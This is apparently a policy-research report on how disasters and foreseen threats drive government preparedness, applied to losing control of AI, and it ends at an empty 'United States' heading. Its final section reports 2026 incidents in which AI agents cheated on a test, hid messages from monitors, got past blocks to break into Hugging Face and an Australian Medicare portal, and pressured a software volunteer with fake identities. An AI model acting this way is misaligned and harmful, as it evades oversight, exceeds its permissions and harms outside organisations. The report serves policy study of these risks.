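In each of the three cases, an organised group already wanted the change. Before the 1868 flood, the Swiss Forestry Association had argued that deforestation was making floods worse, with little political effect. After the flood, the federal government took up the cause and hydraulic engineers let the foresters lead. A new constitutional article in 1874 and laws in 1876 and 1877 brought forests and rivers under national supervision. When the 1876 flood came, these reforms were already under way and largely satisfied the demand for action.

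The 1978 flood strengthened the case for marking out risk zones, but legislators did not take it into account in the Spatial Planning Act of 1979. By the time of the 1987 flood, a coalition of environmental groups, experts and officials had gained power relative to farmers, municipalities and landowners, and it got many of its ideas into a new hydraulic engineering law in 1991. The coalition's influence may not be the only reason the outcomes differed, because the 1987 flood also did over a third more damage.

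After the 2005 flood, Swiss federal agencies that already favoured an integrated approach expanded forecasting, early warning and emergency planning. This is the clearest Swiss example of a disaster improving preparedness. It is debatable whether the flood also caused a paradigm shift. Glaus and colleagues do not count the floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000 as causes of one, because an important decision about giving rivers more space came before them. The same reasoning makes the 2005 flood a doubtful cause, since the agencies had already published their integrated guidelines in 2001.

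Press and parliamentary attention mattered less than many theories of agenda-setting predict. Glaus and colleagues counted articles in four German-language newspapers for a year after each flood from 1910 onwards, and parliamentary interventions in the next two sessions. Only the 2005 flood stood out on either measure. The 1987 flood changed national policy without attracting unusual attention from journalists or members of parliament. Glaus and colleagues suggest this is because the cantons manage most flood risk and specialists in the federal administration handle the rest. Attention might matter more in a field where politicians make more of the decisions.

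### Why relief gets more money than preparedness

Elected politicians may gain few votes by preparing for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, but raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

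Preparedness spending did have a large effect on damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 per cent increase in spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Later cycles bring further savings, but interest and depreciation make each cycle's saving worth about a third less than the last, and the total comes to about $15 per dollar spent.

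The standard error implies that the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. Healy and Malhotra also caution that these are averages, and that the next project a government funds may achieve less. Their definition of preparedness includes physical works such as flood defences. They could not detect any reduction in damage from spending on better emergency response, such as training and contingency planning, beyond that of preparedness spending in general. But they measured only damage to property and crops, and a good response plan may mainly save lives.

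From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.41 a person to 53 cents. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall after 2000 to the government's new focus on terrorism, so the September 11 attacks may have drawn money away from preparing for other disasters.

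Local disasters did not reliably increase preparedness either. When a county suffered more damage, it received more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that, after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had focused on the government's failures to help victims. If so, officials learned from these disasters to get better at relief.

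Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters behave this way, and found that it mattered who received the money. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Most preparedness spending is also for shared purposes. Short-sightedness did not seem to be the main reason, because the results were similar for spending over three years and spending only in the year before the election.

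Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about preparedness. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent would put prevention, which included both preparedness and measures that reduce damage in advance, ahead of relief, and 20 per cent would do the opposite. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Because the first survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, the second repeated its main questions after concern had fallen, and the results were similar.

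Survey answers have no direct consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found that state legislatures put 11 referendums solely about natural disaster preparedness on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of legislative referendums in general. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster, but the results do not suggest that voters are indifferent to preparedness.

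The two sets of findings are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told people what a governor had spent, and voters in a referendum see the spending on the ballot. Healy and Malhotra studied presidential elections, in which few voters are likely to know whether their county received a flood defence grant. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise their preparations, and voters cannot reward preparations they never hear about. If this account is right, publicity could make voters more likely to reward preparation, but neither study tested that in a real election.

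### A threat that has never struck

Of these findings, the Swiss one about coalitions applies most readily to loss of control over AI, because the foresters and the environmental coalition did much of their work before the floods. Specialists can write a response plan and argue for it inside government without waiting for a disaster. The Swiss record also suggests that winning over the responsible agencies may matter more than press coverage. But Switzerland had agencies in charge of rivers. If nobody in government is responsible for AI emergencies, there may be no one to adopt the plan.

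Three Mile Island is the closest of these cases to a serious AI near miss, and it affected preparedness mainly through a regulator that already existed and had power over licences. The defeat of the evacuation amendment suggests that if AI becomes as divisive as nuclear power was, opponents of preparedness measures may treat them as attempts to stop the technology. People who disagree about how fast AI should develop could more easily agree on a duty officer who takes incident reports at any hour.

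The negative result from 85 countries is harder to apply to unprecedented AI threats. A government should learn more from the first disaster of a new kind than from its twentieth flood, and a government with no plan has more room to improve. But it also has fewer specialists who can turn the lesson into a plan. The data from Nohrstedt and colleagues don't show which of these would matter more.

Healy and Malhotra's figure of $15 saved per dollar spent on preparedness does not apply to loss of control of AI. They derived it from disasters that recur often enough to compare outcomes with more and less preparation, and no such record exists for loss of control. Their electoral findings apply in part. Until an AI disaster happens, there are no victims to compensate, so relief for AI disasters does not yet compete with preparedness for them. Relief for floods and storms does compete with AI preparedness,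 and an AI response plan is even less visible to voters than a flood wall. However, a lead agency, a plan and a yearly exercise cost little compared with a dam, so officials may fund them without an electoral reward.

Public support for preventing disasters may also depend less on having experienced one than it seems. Gilens and colleagues found no evidence that personal experience of disaster explained people's support for prevention. But they asked only about natural and public health disasters, and most people can picture a flood or an epidemic more easily than an AI system that nobody can stop.

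Nohrstedt and colleagues call for research into whether countries can improve their policies by learning from disasters elsewhere. No country has yet had a disaster caused by losing control of AI, so officials would have to learn from smaller incidents or other kinds of hazard.

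## Threats that governments prepared for before disaster struck at home

Governments have sometimes prepared for a kind of disaster they had not yet suffered. The American political scientist Rob DeLeo uses the term "anticipatory policymaking" for government action against a problem before its main harm has occurred. DeLeo (2010), in *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems*, tried to extend Birkland's idea of a focusing event to bird flu, which had worried American officials without infecting anyone in the United States. His later book, *Anticipatory Policymaking*, covers pandemic flu, nanotechnology and climate change. It treats such threats as a distinct type of problem, in which people worry now about a harm projected for the future.

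When a threat has not yet harmed anyone at home, something else has to make it seem real. This may be an indicator, such as a count of infections abroad, a projection of how many people a pandemic would kill, or a distant event that harms people in another country or, in one case, hits another planet. None of these is enough unless somebody persuades officials that it signals a coming crisis.

As Murphy reports in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo sees several reasons why governments rarely act this early. They are reluctant to spend scarce money on a problem that may not exist when they already face many real ones. Politicians also like to show results, which is hard if the disaster never comes. For example, no bird flu pandemic occurred, so nobody could test America's bird flu planning against one.

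*Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo, 2017) argues that slowly rising indicators are easier to ignore than fast ones but lead to more policy change when officials do notice them. Bird flu caused small outbreaks in Southeast Asia for several years, which gave advocates time to develop solutions and build coalitions. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 got immediate attention but produced few new national laws. COVID-19 partly fits this pattern. DeLeo and colleagues list eleven federal laws passed in response between March and August 2020, all of which dealt with the current crisis rather than with preventing another.

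Another possible explanation for the difference is that Congress had already passed its main pandemic preparedness laws by the time swine flu arrived, so it had less left to do. DeLeo's comparison covers too few diseases to separate the effect of speed from the effect of coming second. Even when a threat grows gradually, advocates may not get attention, as happened with the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s.

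### Bird flu and the pandemic plan of 2005

The bird flu virus H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, killing six, and returned in 2003. *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister 2005) reports that the World Health Organization had counted 122 human cases since the virus's return, 62 of them fatal, by November 1, 2005. All were in four Asian countries, and the virus did not spread easily between people. Attention in Congress rose with even a handful of cases, but DeLeo and colleagues found no significant link between bird flu cases and the number of New York Times stories. Congress may therefore have reacted to the case counts without much pressure from the press, though one newspaper is a narrow measure of press attention.

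Specialists had been working on solutions for years. Federal planning for a flu pandemic began in the early 1990s, and the health department published a draft plan in August 2004. *The Administration's Preparation for Avian Flu* lists expert reports from 2001 to 2003 on vaccine supply, drug stockpiles and gaps in public health. In February 2003 the administration requested a modest $100 million to secure vaccine supplies, and Congress provided half. In October 2004 a production failure at one plant cut off half the country's expected supply of injectable seasonal flu vaccine. Lister calls the resulting shortage an "unplanned mini-drill" for a pandemic.

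The plan's most powerful champion was President George W. Bush. In the summer of 2005 he read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, that the country needed a national strategy. Townsend, who was already busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, recalled her doubts in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hindsight can make such memories too neat, but the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops* quoted Bush on the threat in October 2005 and reported that the book had heightened his concern.

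In late September 2005, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, told senators in a closed briefing that a pandemic could kill between 100,000 and 2 million Americans. The next day the Senate added $3.9 billion for flu preparations to a defence spending bill. Harris (2005), in *Fear of Flu Outbreak Rattles Washington*, reported that officials had published the same figures many times before, but that some people at the briefing found them more urgent in private. Hurricane Katrina had struck a month earlier, and the government's poor response had embarrassed both parties. Irwin Redlener, a disaster specialist at Columbia University, called the new interest in flu a "post-Katrina effect". So a different kind of disaster at home helped to produce the pandemic plan.

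In *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2005) asked Congress on November 1 for $7.1 billion. The request included $2.8 billion for faster ways of making vaccine, $1.2 billion for doses of an existing bird flu vaccine and $1 billion for antiviral drugs. Only $583 million, about 8 per cent, was for pandemic preparedness in the narrower sense, including $100 million to help states complete and practise their plans. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December and another $2.3 billion the following June. It also passed a law protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits and, in 2006, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which put the health department in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies.

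The burst of funding was short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), the health department's money for pandemic flu rose from $182 million in fiscal year 2005 to $5.68 billion in 2006, then fell to $100 million in 2007. The fall looks steeper than it was because the 2006 total includes $2.3 billion that the administration had requested for 2007. But in 2007 Bush vetoed two large spending bills that contained $625 million and $764 million for pandemic flu, in disputes mostly about other issues. Cabinet members rehearsed the plan for a few years, but their successors shelved or never completed much of it. Officials still drew on parts of it in 2020. Tom Bossert, who worked in Bush's White House, thought such a plan needs a yearly budget, experienced leaders and institutions that outlast a president.

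Acting early can also go badly wrong. In 1976, federal officials began a mass vaccination campaign against a new swine flu virus they thought was related to the 1918 virus. The new virus did not spread. Lister reports that the vaccine was linked to a rare neurological condition that affected more than 500 people and killed 32, and that the episode damaged confidence in health officials.

### Sarin, novels and biological attacks

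Pandemic planners also benefited from preparations for bioterrorism. States had to write pandemic plans to receive their federal bioterrorism grants, so officials already had a way to spread the planning beyond Washington. Interest in bioterrorism had grown after March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but the cult had also tried to spread anthrax. Collier and Lakoff write in *The Problem of Securing Health* that the attack and revelations about Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons made calls for biodefence more credible.

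The champions of preparing for bioterrorism included D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and Richard Clarke, a White House security official. They wanted much more money for medical research and public health, and wanted both fields to become part of national security. Supporters could also argue that the spending would help against natural outbreaks even if no attack came. Public health specialists had worried for years about neglected health departments, so bioterrorism gave them a new reason for improvements they already favoured.

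Planners could not point to a rising number of biological attacks on American cities. Collier and Lakoff explain that planners in this position replace statistics with scenarios, exercises and models, which let officials act out an event that has not happened. Fiction served a similar purpose. President Bill Clinton read Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials how plausible it was. In a March 1998 exercise about an engineered virus, officials found serious gaps in their ability to respond. Two months later, Clinton appointed Clarke as national coordinator for counter-terrorism. In 1999, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began to stockpile antibiotics and other medical supplies for an attack.

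The federal government therefore already had a coordinator, a stockpile and some practice, but not much money for the work, when the anthrax letters killed five people in autumn 2001. Collier and Lakoff report that federal spending on civilian biodefence research rose from $294.8 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. Advocates built the institutions in response to a foreign attack and some imagined ones, but got most of the money only after attacks at home.

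In June 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack and convinced officials that the country was highly vulnerable. It helped to inspire a programme in 2002–2003 to vaccinate up to ten million emergency and health workers, but only about 40,000 civilians took part. The scenario was vivid, but it did not persuade most nurses to accept a personal risk. The vaccine could kill, nobody could estimate how likely an attack was, and many hospital staff doubted that one would come.

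### The comet that hit Jupiter

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The collision met almost no part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because astronomers had predicted it more than a year before, it harmed nobody, and it happened on another planet. But it gave the public pictures of what a large impact looks like.

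NASA, the US space agency, had a solution ready by 1992. In 1991, when George Brown, a California congressman trained in physics, chaired the House science committee, Congress first asked the agency to study the danger of impacts. The resulting report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), proposed a network of telescopes that could raise discoveries of near-Earth asteroids from a few a month to as many as a thousand. A nearly complete census of the large ones would then take about 25 years instead of several centuries. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told the committee that the proposal had had very little support outside the committee a decade earlier.

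Soon after the collision, Brown's committee added a clause to a NASA bill requiring a plan, due by February 1, 1995, to catalogue comets and asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and are more than about a kilometre wide. NASA put Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, in charge of the group that would write the plan. NASA did not commit until 1998 to finding 90 per cent of the large near-Earth asteroids within ten years.

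The four-year gap makes it hard to credit the impacts on Jupiter alone for the survey. In March 1998, astronomers announced that an asteroid might pass within 40,000 kilometres of the Earth in 2028. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, they revised the distance to 950,000 kilometres within a day. Two popular films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer. The survey also cost only a few million dollars a year, and almost nobody had a reason to oppose it.

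It worked well. Halfway through the ten years, SpaceRef reported, astronomers had found more than half of the asteroids a kilometre wide. In 2005 Congress gave NASA the harder task of finding 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, in a law that it named after Brown. Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) records that NASA was still working on this when a House subcommittee reviewed its progress in May 2025. Finding asteroids is only the start of preparedness, and NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not rehearse their response to an impact until 2013, almost two decades after the comet.

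### The ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so less ozone would mean more skin cancer. This harm was a projection, and no doctor could attribute a patient's cancer to CFCs. The chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade, arguing that the science was uncertain. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

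In March 1985, governments signed a framework agreement to protect the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The discovery of this "hole" is often said to have led to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty of September 1987 that required countries to cut production and use of CFCs. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later maintained that the hole did not affect the talks, because scientists had not yet established what caused it. He was better placed to judge what delegates discussed than how far public alarm had made their governments willing to agree.

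Other conditions were favourable. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, had spent years pressing governments for a treaty, and his agency gave them somewhere to negotiate. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell substitutes, and common rules would bind its competitors too. The treaty's first target was only to halve the use of the main CFCs, but countries could tighten it as evidence came in, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. They have now eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

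The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can regulate an industry before its products have identifiable victims. It was a programme of prevention, with no emergency plan or exercises, and it offers little guidance on how to respond once a disaster has begun.

### The year-2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Some failed early, and in 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. These small failures showed that the fault was real. Programmers could find it by reading the code or moving a test computer's clock forward, and everyone knew the date when the remaining faults would matter.

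The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager publicised the Year 2000 computer problem in 1993, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned President Clinton about it in 1996. In February 1998 Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a former budget official, to direct the federal effort. Congressman Stephen Horn gave departments letter grades for their progress, which let the public compare them. By the end of March 1999, the government reported that 92 per cent of its most important systems were ready. It also wrote contingency plans and opened a centre to collect reports of failures over the New Year.

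The Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs, of which the federal government's share was around $8.5 billion. But each bank or airline had a strong interest in fixing its own computers, and no industry profited from leaving them broken.

When the date came, little went wrong. An American system for processing spy satellite data failed, but power, banking and air travel continued. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few serious problems. Supporters of the preparations replied that the worst faults had been in heavily computerised countries and that others had benefited from software repaired elsewhere. The quiet New Year fits both views, so it cannot settle the argument. DeLeo describes the same difficulty in showing results, though here the deadline at least forced people to act.

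### The Hart–Rudman commission

In 1998 the US defence secretary set up a commission on national security under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In its first report, in September 1999, the commission predicted that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers" as hostile groups acquired more destructive weapons. In early 2001 it proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would bring together the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

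Few journalists covered the proposal. Congressman Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the agency, but Congress did not pass it. In May 2001 Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to review the country's readiness for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but the review had barely begun by September 11. In November 2002, Congress created a Department of Homeland Security that included all four organisations. The commission had supplied a solution in advance, as Cairney advises, but Congress adopted it only after the attacks.

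The neglect came even though terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and two American embassies in Africa in 1998. Washington also took terrorism seriously enough to be building up its defences against biological attack in the same years. The commission probably met more resistance because it asked for a bigger reorganisation. An existing agency could take on a drug stockpile as an extra task, but a new homeland agency would take staff and powers from several departments and threaten the congressional committees that oversaw them. There was also very little time to act on the commission's main proposal, which came out less than eight months before the attacks. By comparison, eight years passed between the first human cases of H5N1 and the pandemic plan.

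### What the cases have in common

| Case | Measurable indicator | Visible analogue elsewhere | Deadline | Cheap remedy | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | Human cases and deaths | Outbreaks in Asia | None | No; $7.1 billion requested | Little |
| Bioterrorism before 2001 | None | Tokyo attack, though chemical | None | Yes, at first | Little |
| Asteroids | Share of large asteroids found | Comet striking Jupiter | None | Yes | Almost none |
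| Ozone layer | Ozone levels | Hole over Antarctica | None | Fairly, once substitutes were in prospect | Strong until 1986 |
| Year-2000 problem | Share of systems repaired | Early failures of small systems | January 1, 2000 | No; about $100 billion | Little |
| Hart–Rudman proposals | None | Attacks at home and abroad | None | No; a large reorganisation | Agencies and committees with powers to lose |

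No single condition separates the five successes from the failure, though weak opposition comes closest. In the ozone case, the treaty followed soon after the strongest opponent changed sides. The total cost seems to matter less than who would have to give something up. Bioterrorism preparedness began without an indicator, four of the successes had no deadline, and every case, including the failure, had a visible analogue.

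Six cases cannot test that idea, however, or show how often early warnings succeed. People remember bird flu and ozone because governments acted, and Hart and Rudman because the attacks came. Estimating a success rate would require a list of all serious warnings in some period, including those that officials ignored and everyone has since forgotten. Most such lists would probably contain many more failures. Four of the five successes were also mainly American, and their champions included two presidents and a congressional committee chairman, whose help few causes can count on.

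The cases do at least show that a government can put a threat into its plans, budgets and exercises before that threat has caused a disaster at home. Other disasters often help, though. Katrina sped up the flu plan, and the attacks of 2001 prompted most of the country's biodefence funding.

### How far autonomous AI resembles them

Bioterrorism in the late 1990s is the closest match for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Planners had no case counts and had to imagine the event. A small group of specialists pressed the argument and could point to an attack abroad, in Tokyo. If AI follows the same course, it is realistic to aim for a named coordinator, a response plan and some exercises before a disaster, but not large budgets. The first serious loss of control would be a distant event for every country except the one where it happened, as the Tokyo attack was for the United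 States.

The resemblance is weaker for indicators. Test scores for AI systems can rise as visibly as bird flu cases did, but three flu pandemics in the twentieth century had shown what a new virus could lead to, while no similar history connects test scores with a loss of control. Scores may also rise too fast for the slow coalition-building that DeLeo describes. An asteroid survey has another advantage over any attempt to monitor AI, because a sufficiently capable AI system might hide.

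A plan for responding to an AI emergency would be cheap, like the early asteroid survey, and would impose few burdens on anyone. Preventing the emergency by restricting what developers may build is much closer to the ozone problem before 1986. DuPont could give up CFCs because it expected to sell other chemicals that did the same job. AI companies have no obvious substitute, because an agent's ability to act without supervision makes it useful but also makes losing control of it dangerous.

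AI also lacks a date like January 1, 2000. Forecasts of when systems might become capable of escaping control differ by years, and an official can always wait for a better one. Legislators can set smaller deadlines, as Brown's committee did when it gave NASA until February 1995 to produce a plan. But owners of computers with the year-2000 fault also had their own reason to fix it, because they expected to suffer from it. Even with such a deadline, a company that could lose control of an AI agent has less reason to prepare unless a government requires it to, because much of the damage may fall on other people.

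## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what governments did

In the summer of 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted against outside people and organisations without being told to. Nobody died and the damage was small, but ministers and legislators in several countries then had to decide whether failures of this size were a reason to prepare for much larger ones. Their decisions are the first real test of agenda-setting theory on loss of control. The three incidents most relevant to that test all took place within six weeks.

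### Hugging Face, the AI Security Institute and Medicare

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack, and in that first account called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

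OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could solve hard cybersecurity problems, with some safeguards off and no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared piece of software in May, and later used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know how much the agents' behavior mattered. Their repair of the software happened to delete the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were communicating and online again. From July 10 they worked their way into Hugging Face's systems over several days, looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, and its staff connected the activity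 to Hugging Face the next day.

The test helps explain the agents' persistence. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents had already found an answer by cheating but kept going because they misunderstood the marking rules, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They obtained some private data and login details from Hugging Face. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot", a term in AI safety writing for an event short of catastrophe that greatly raises concern about one.

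Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to a piece published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California congressman. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta disclosed a similar case.

The second incident happened inside a government, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer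 to accept it, but the volunteer refused. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped in this case. It had also turned off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did in such tests. Some runs contained mistaken instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and had depended on alert people, which makes this a near miss.

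The third incident was the earliest, but it stayed hidden the longest. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates it to June 18. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and into closed parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read files there and wrote some of its own to an internal server. Officials know of no personal Medicare information that it reached. OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident in September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

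### How well the incidents fit Birkland's definition

| Criterion | Hugging Face | AI Security Institute | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes for the public, no inside OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Relatively rare | At first | Less so, after the July disclosures | Less so, though the target was a government |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Little harm, serious possible harm | No harm found, serious possible harm | Minor harm, serious possible harm |
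| Concentrated | Yes: one company and its users | Yes: a few software developers | Yes: a national institution |
| Officials and public learn together | Nearly | About a week apart | Both learned about three months late |

The Hugging Face break-in was sudden for almost everyone. The only warning signs appeared inside OpenAI, starting about two months earlier, and the company did not recognise them.

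The rarity of the incidents is harder to judge because it changed within weeks. On July 21 nobody could point to a comparable case, and Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". By the end of August, four organisations had announced serious failures to contain their agents (LawAI, 2026). Birkland expects events to lose their effect when they become frequent, but Kingdon found that a second air crash soon after the first strengthened the effect. Nobody died in any of the AI incidents, so people could get used to them more easily than to air crashes.

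The incident meets the harm criterion in Birkland's definition, but it would score almost nothing for deaths or property damage, and it left nothing to photograph. The harm was concentrated in one community, but that community is mostly software developers, who are few and have little political organisation compared with groups such as airline passengers or hospital patients.

The criterion of simultaneous knowledge gives the most surprising result. Hugging Face, the victim, found the failure before OpenAI, the developer, and announced it without knowing who was responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Some federal agents therefore knew shortly before the public did. OpenAI announced its involvement one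 day after discovering it, so it had little time to prepare its version of events, though it then had five weeks to write the full account.

The Hugging Face incident fits the definition better than COVID-19 did, but it hurt almost nobody. Governments would be expected to respond strongly to it if the form of an event is enough to focus attention, but to do little if scale matters more.

The Medicare breach did about as little damage, but it had a recognisable victim, as WannaCry had in Britain. ITPro reported that Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to reveal the breach. By Birkland's reasoning, such a delay should weaken an event by removing the shock. In Australia it seems to have strengthened the event, perhaps because OpenAI had not used the time to shape the story and the government could be angry about the silence as well as the breach.

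### Britain

Britain went furthest towards preparedness, but it committed its most relevant money before any of these incidents became public. On June 30 the defence secretary, Dan Jarvis, presented the *Defence Investment Plan* to Parliament. It included £115 million "to raise our defences against the threats of AI". *Fresh funding aimed at UK Armed Forces' transformation*, a summary by the industry group ADS, already listed autonomous AI agents among the risks the money was meant to address. Hugging Face made its announcement 16 days after Jarvis presented the plan. The sum was small by military standards, at about 0.04 per cent of the £298 billion that the plan committed over four years. The plan also set aside some £2.2 billion for one type of armoured vehicle, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

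On September 7 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314), on the summer's incidents (Narayan, 2026). He explained that the £115 million would pay for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build "a UK Government agentic AI ...". He gave only the combined figure, so the response capability might get most of the money or a small part of it.

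Narayan presented the incidents as serious but preventable. He told Parliament that in one case hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. He also wrote that all the incidents had arisen in testing or development, and that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Yet he added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards. Both claims can be true if the one about prevention mainly concerns the people running the agents and the one about standards concerns the victims, but they imply different policies. The first implies better practice inside AI companies, and the second implies either stricter rules for potential victims or help when an attack gets through.

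The government announced its next measures on October 12, this time naming loss of control as a risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes this as when "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against it. Officials were working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government thought these incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it was designed to handle. Officials would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

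In that announcement, ministers mostly said they would "explore", "look at" or "consider" measures. The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in 2025, and *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that it was already in the House of Lords by the time ministers suggested widening it. Adding to a bill late in its passage is quicker than writing a new one, because the government has already found the parliamentary time. It also means that loss of control is treated as a cybersecurity problem, which suits an agent that breaks into a power company's network but not the slow displacement of people from running important systems.

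More money followed on October 24. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the Budget would include:

- £165 million for AI and biosecurity
- £120 million extra for AISI
- £60 million for a national cyber defence programme called Cyber Shield
- £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure

These add up to £415 million, though some of it may overlap with earlier announcements. Narayan had already mentioned Cyber Shield in the September statement, and the June money had also included a biosecurity programme. The extra money for AISI is for testing models and developing standards, which will help officials know what agents can do but won't give them an emergency service. Only the June money was explicitly for responding to an incident with AI agents.

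Of the five markers of preparedness, Britain therefore has a budget line and the beginnings of a response plan. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre share the work on that plan, but it is still undecided which of them, if either, would take charge during an emergency.

### The United States

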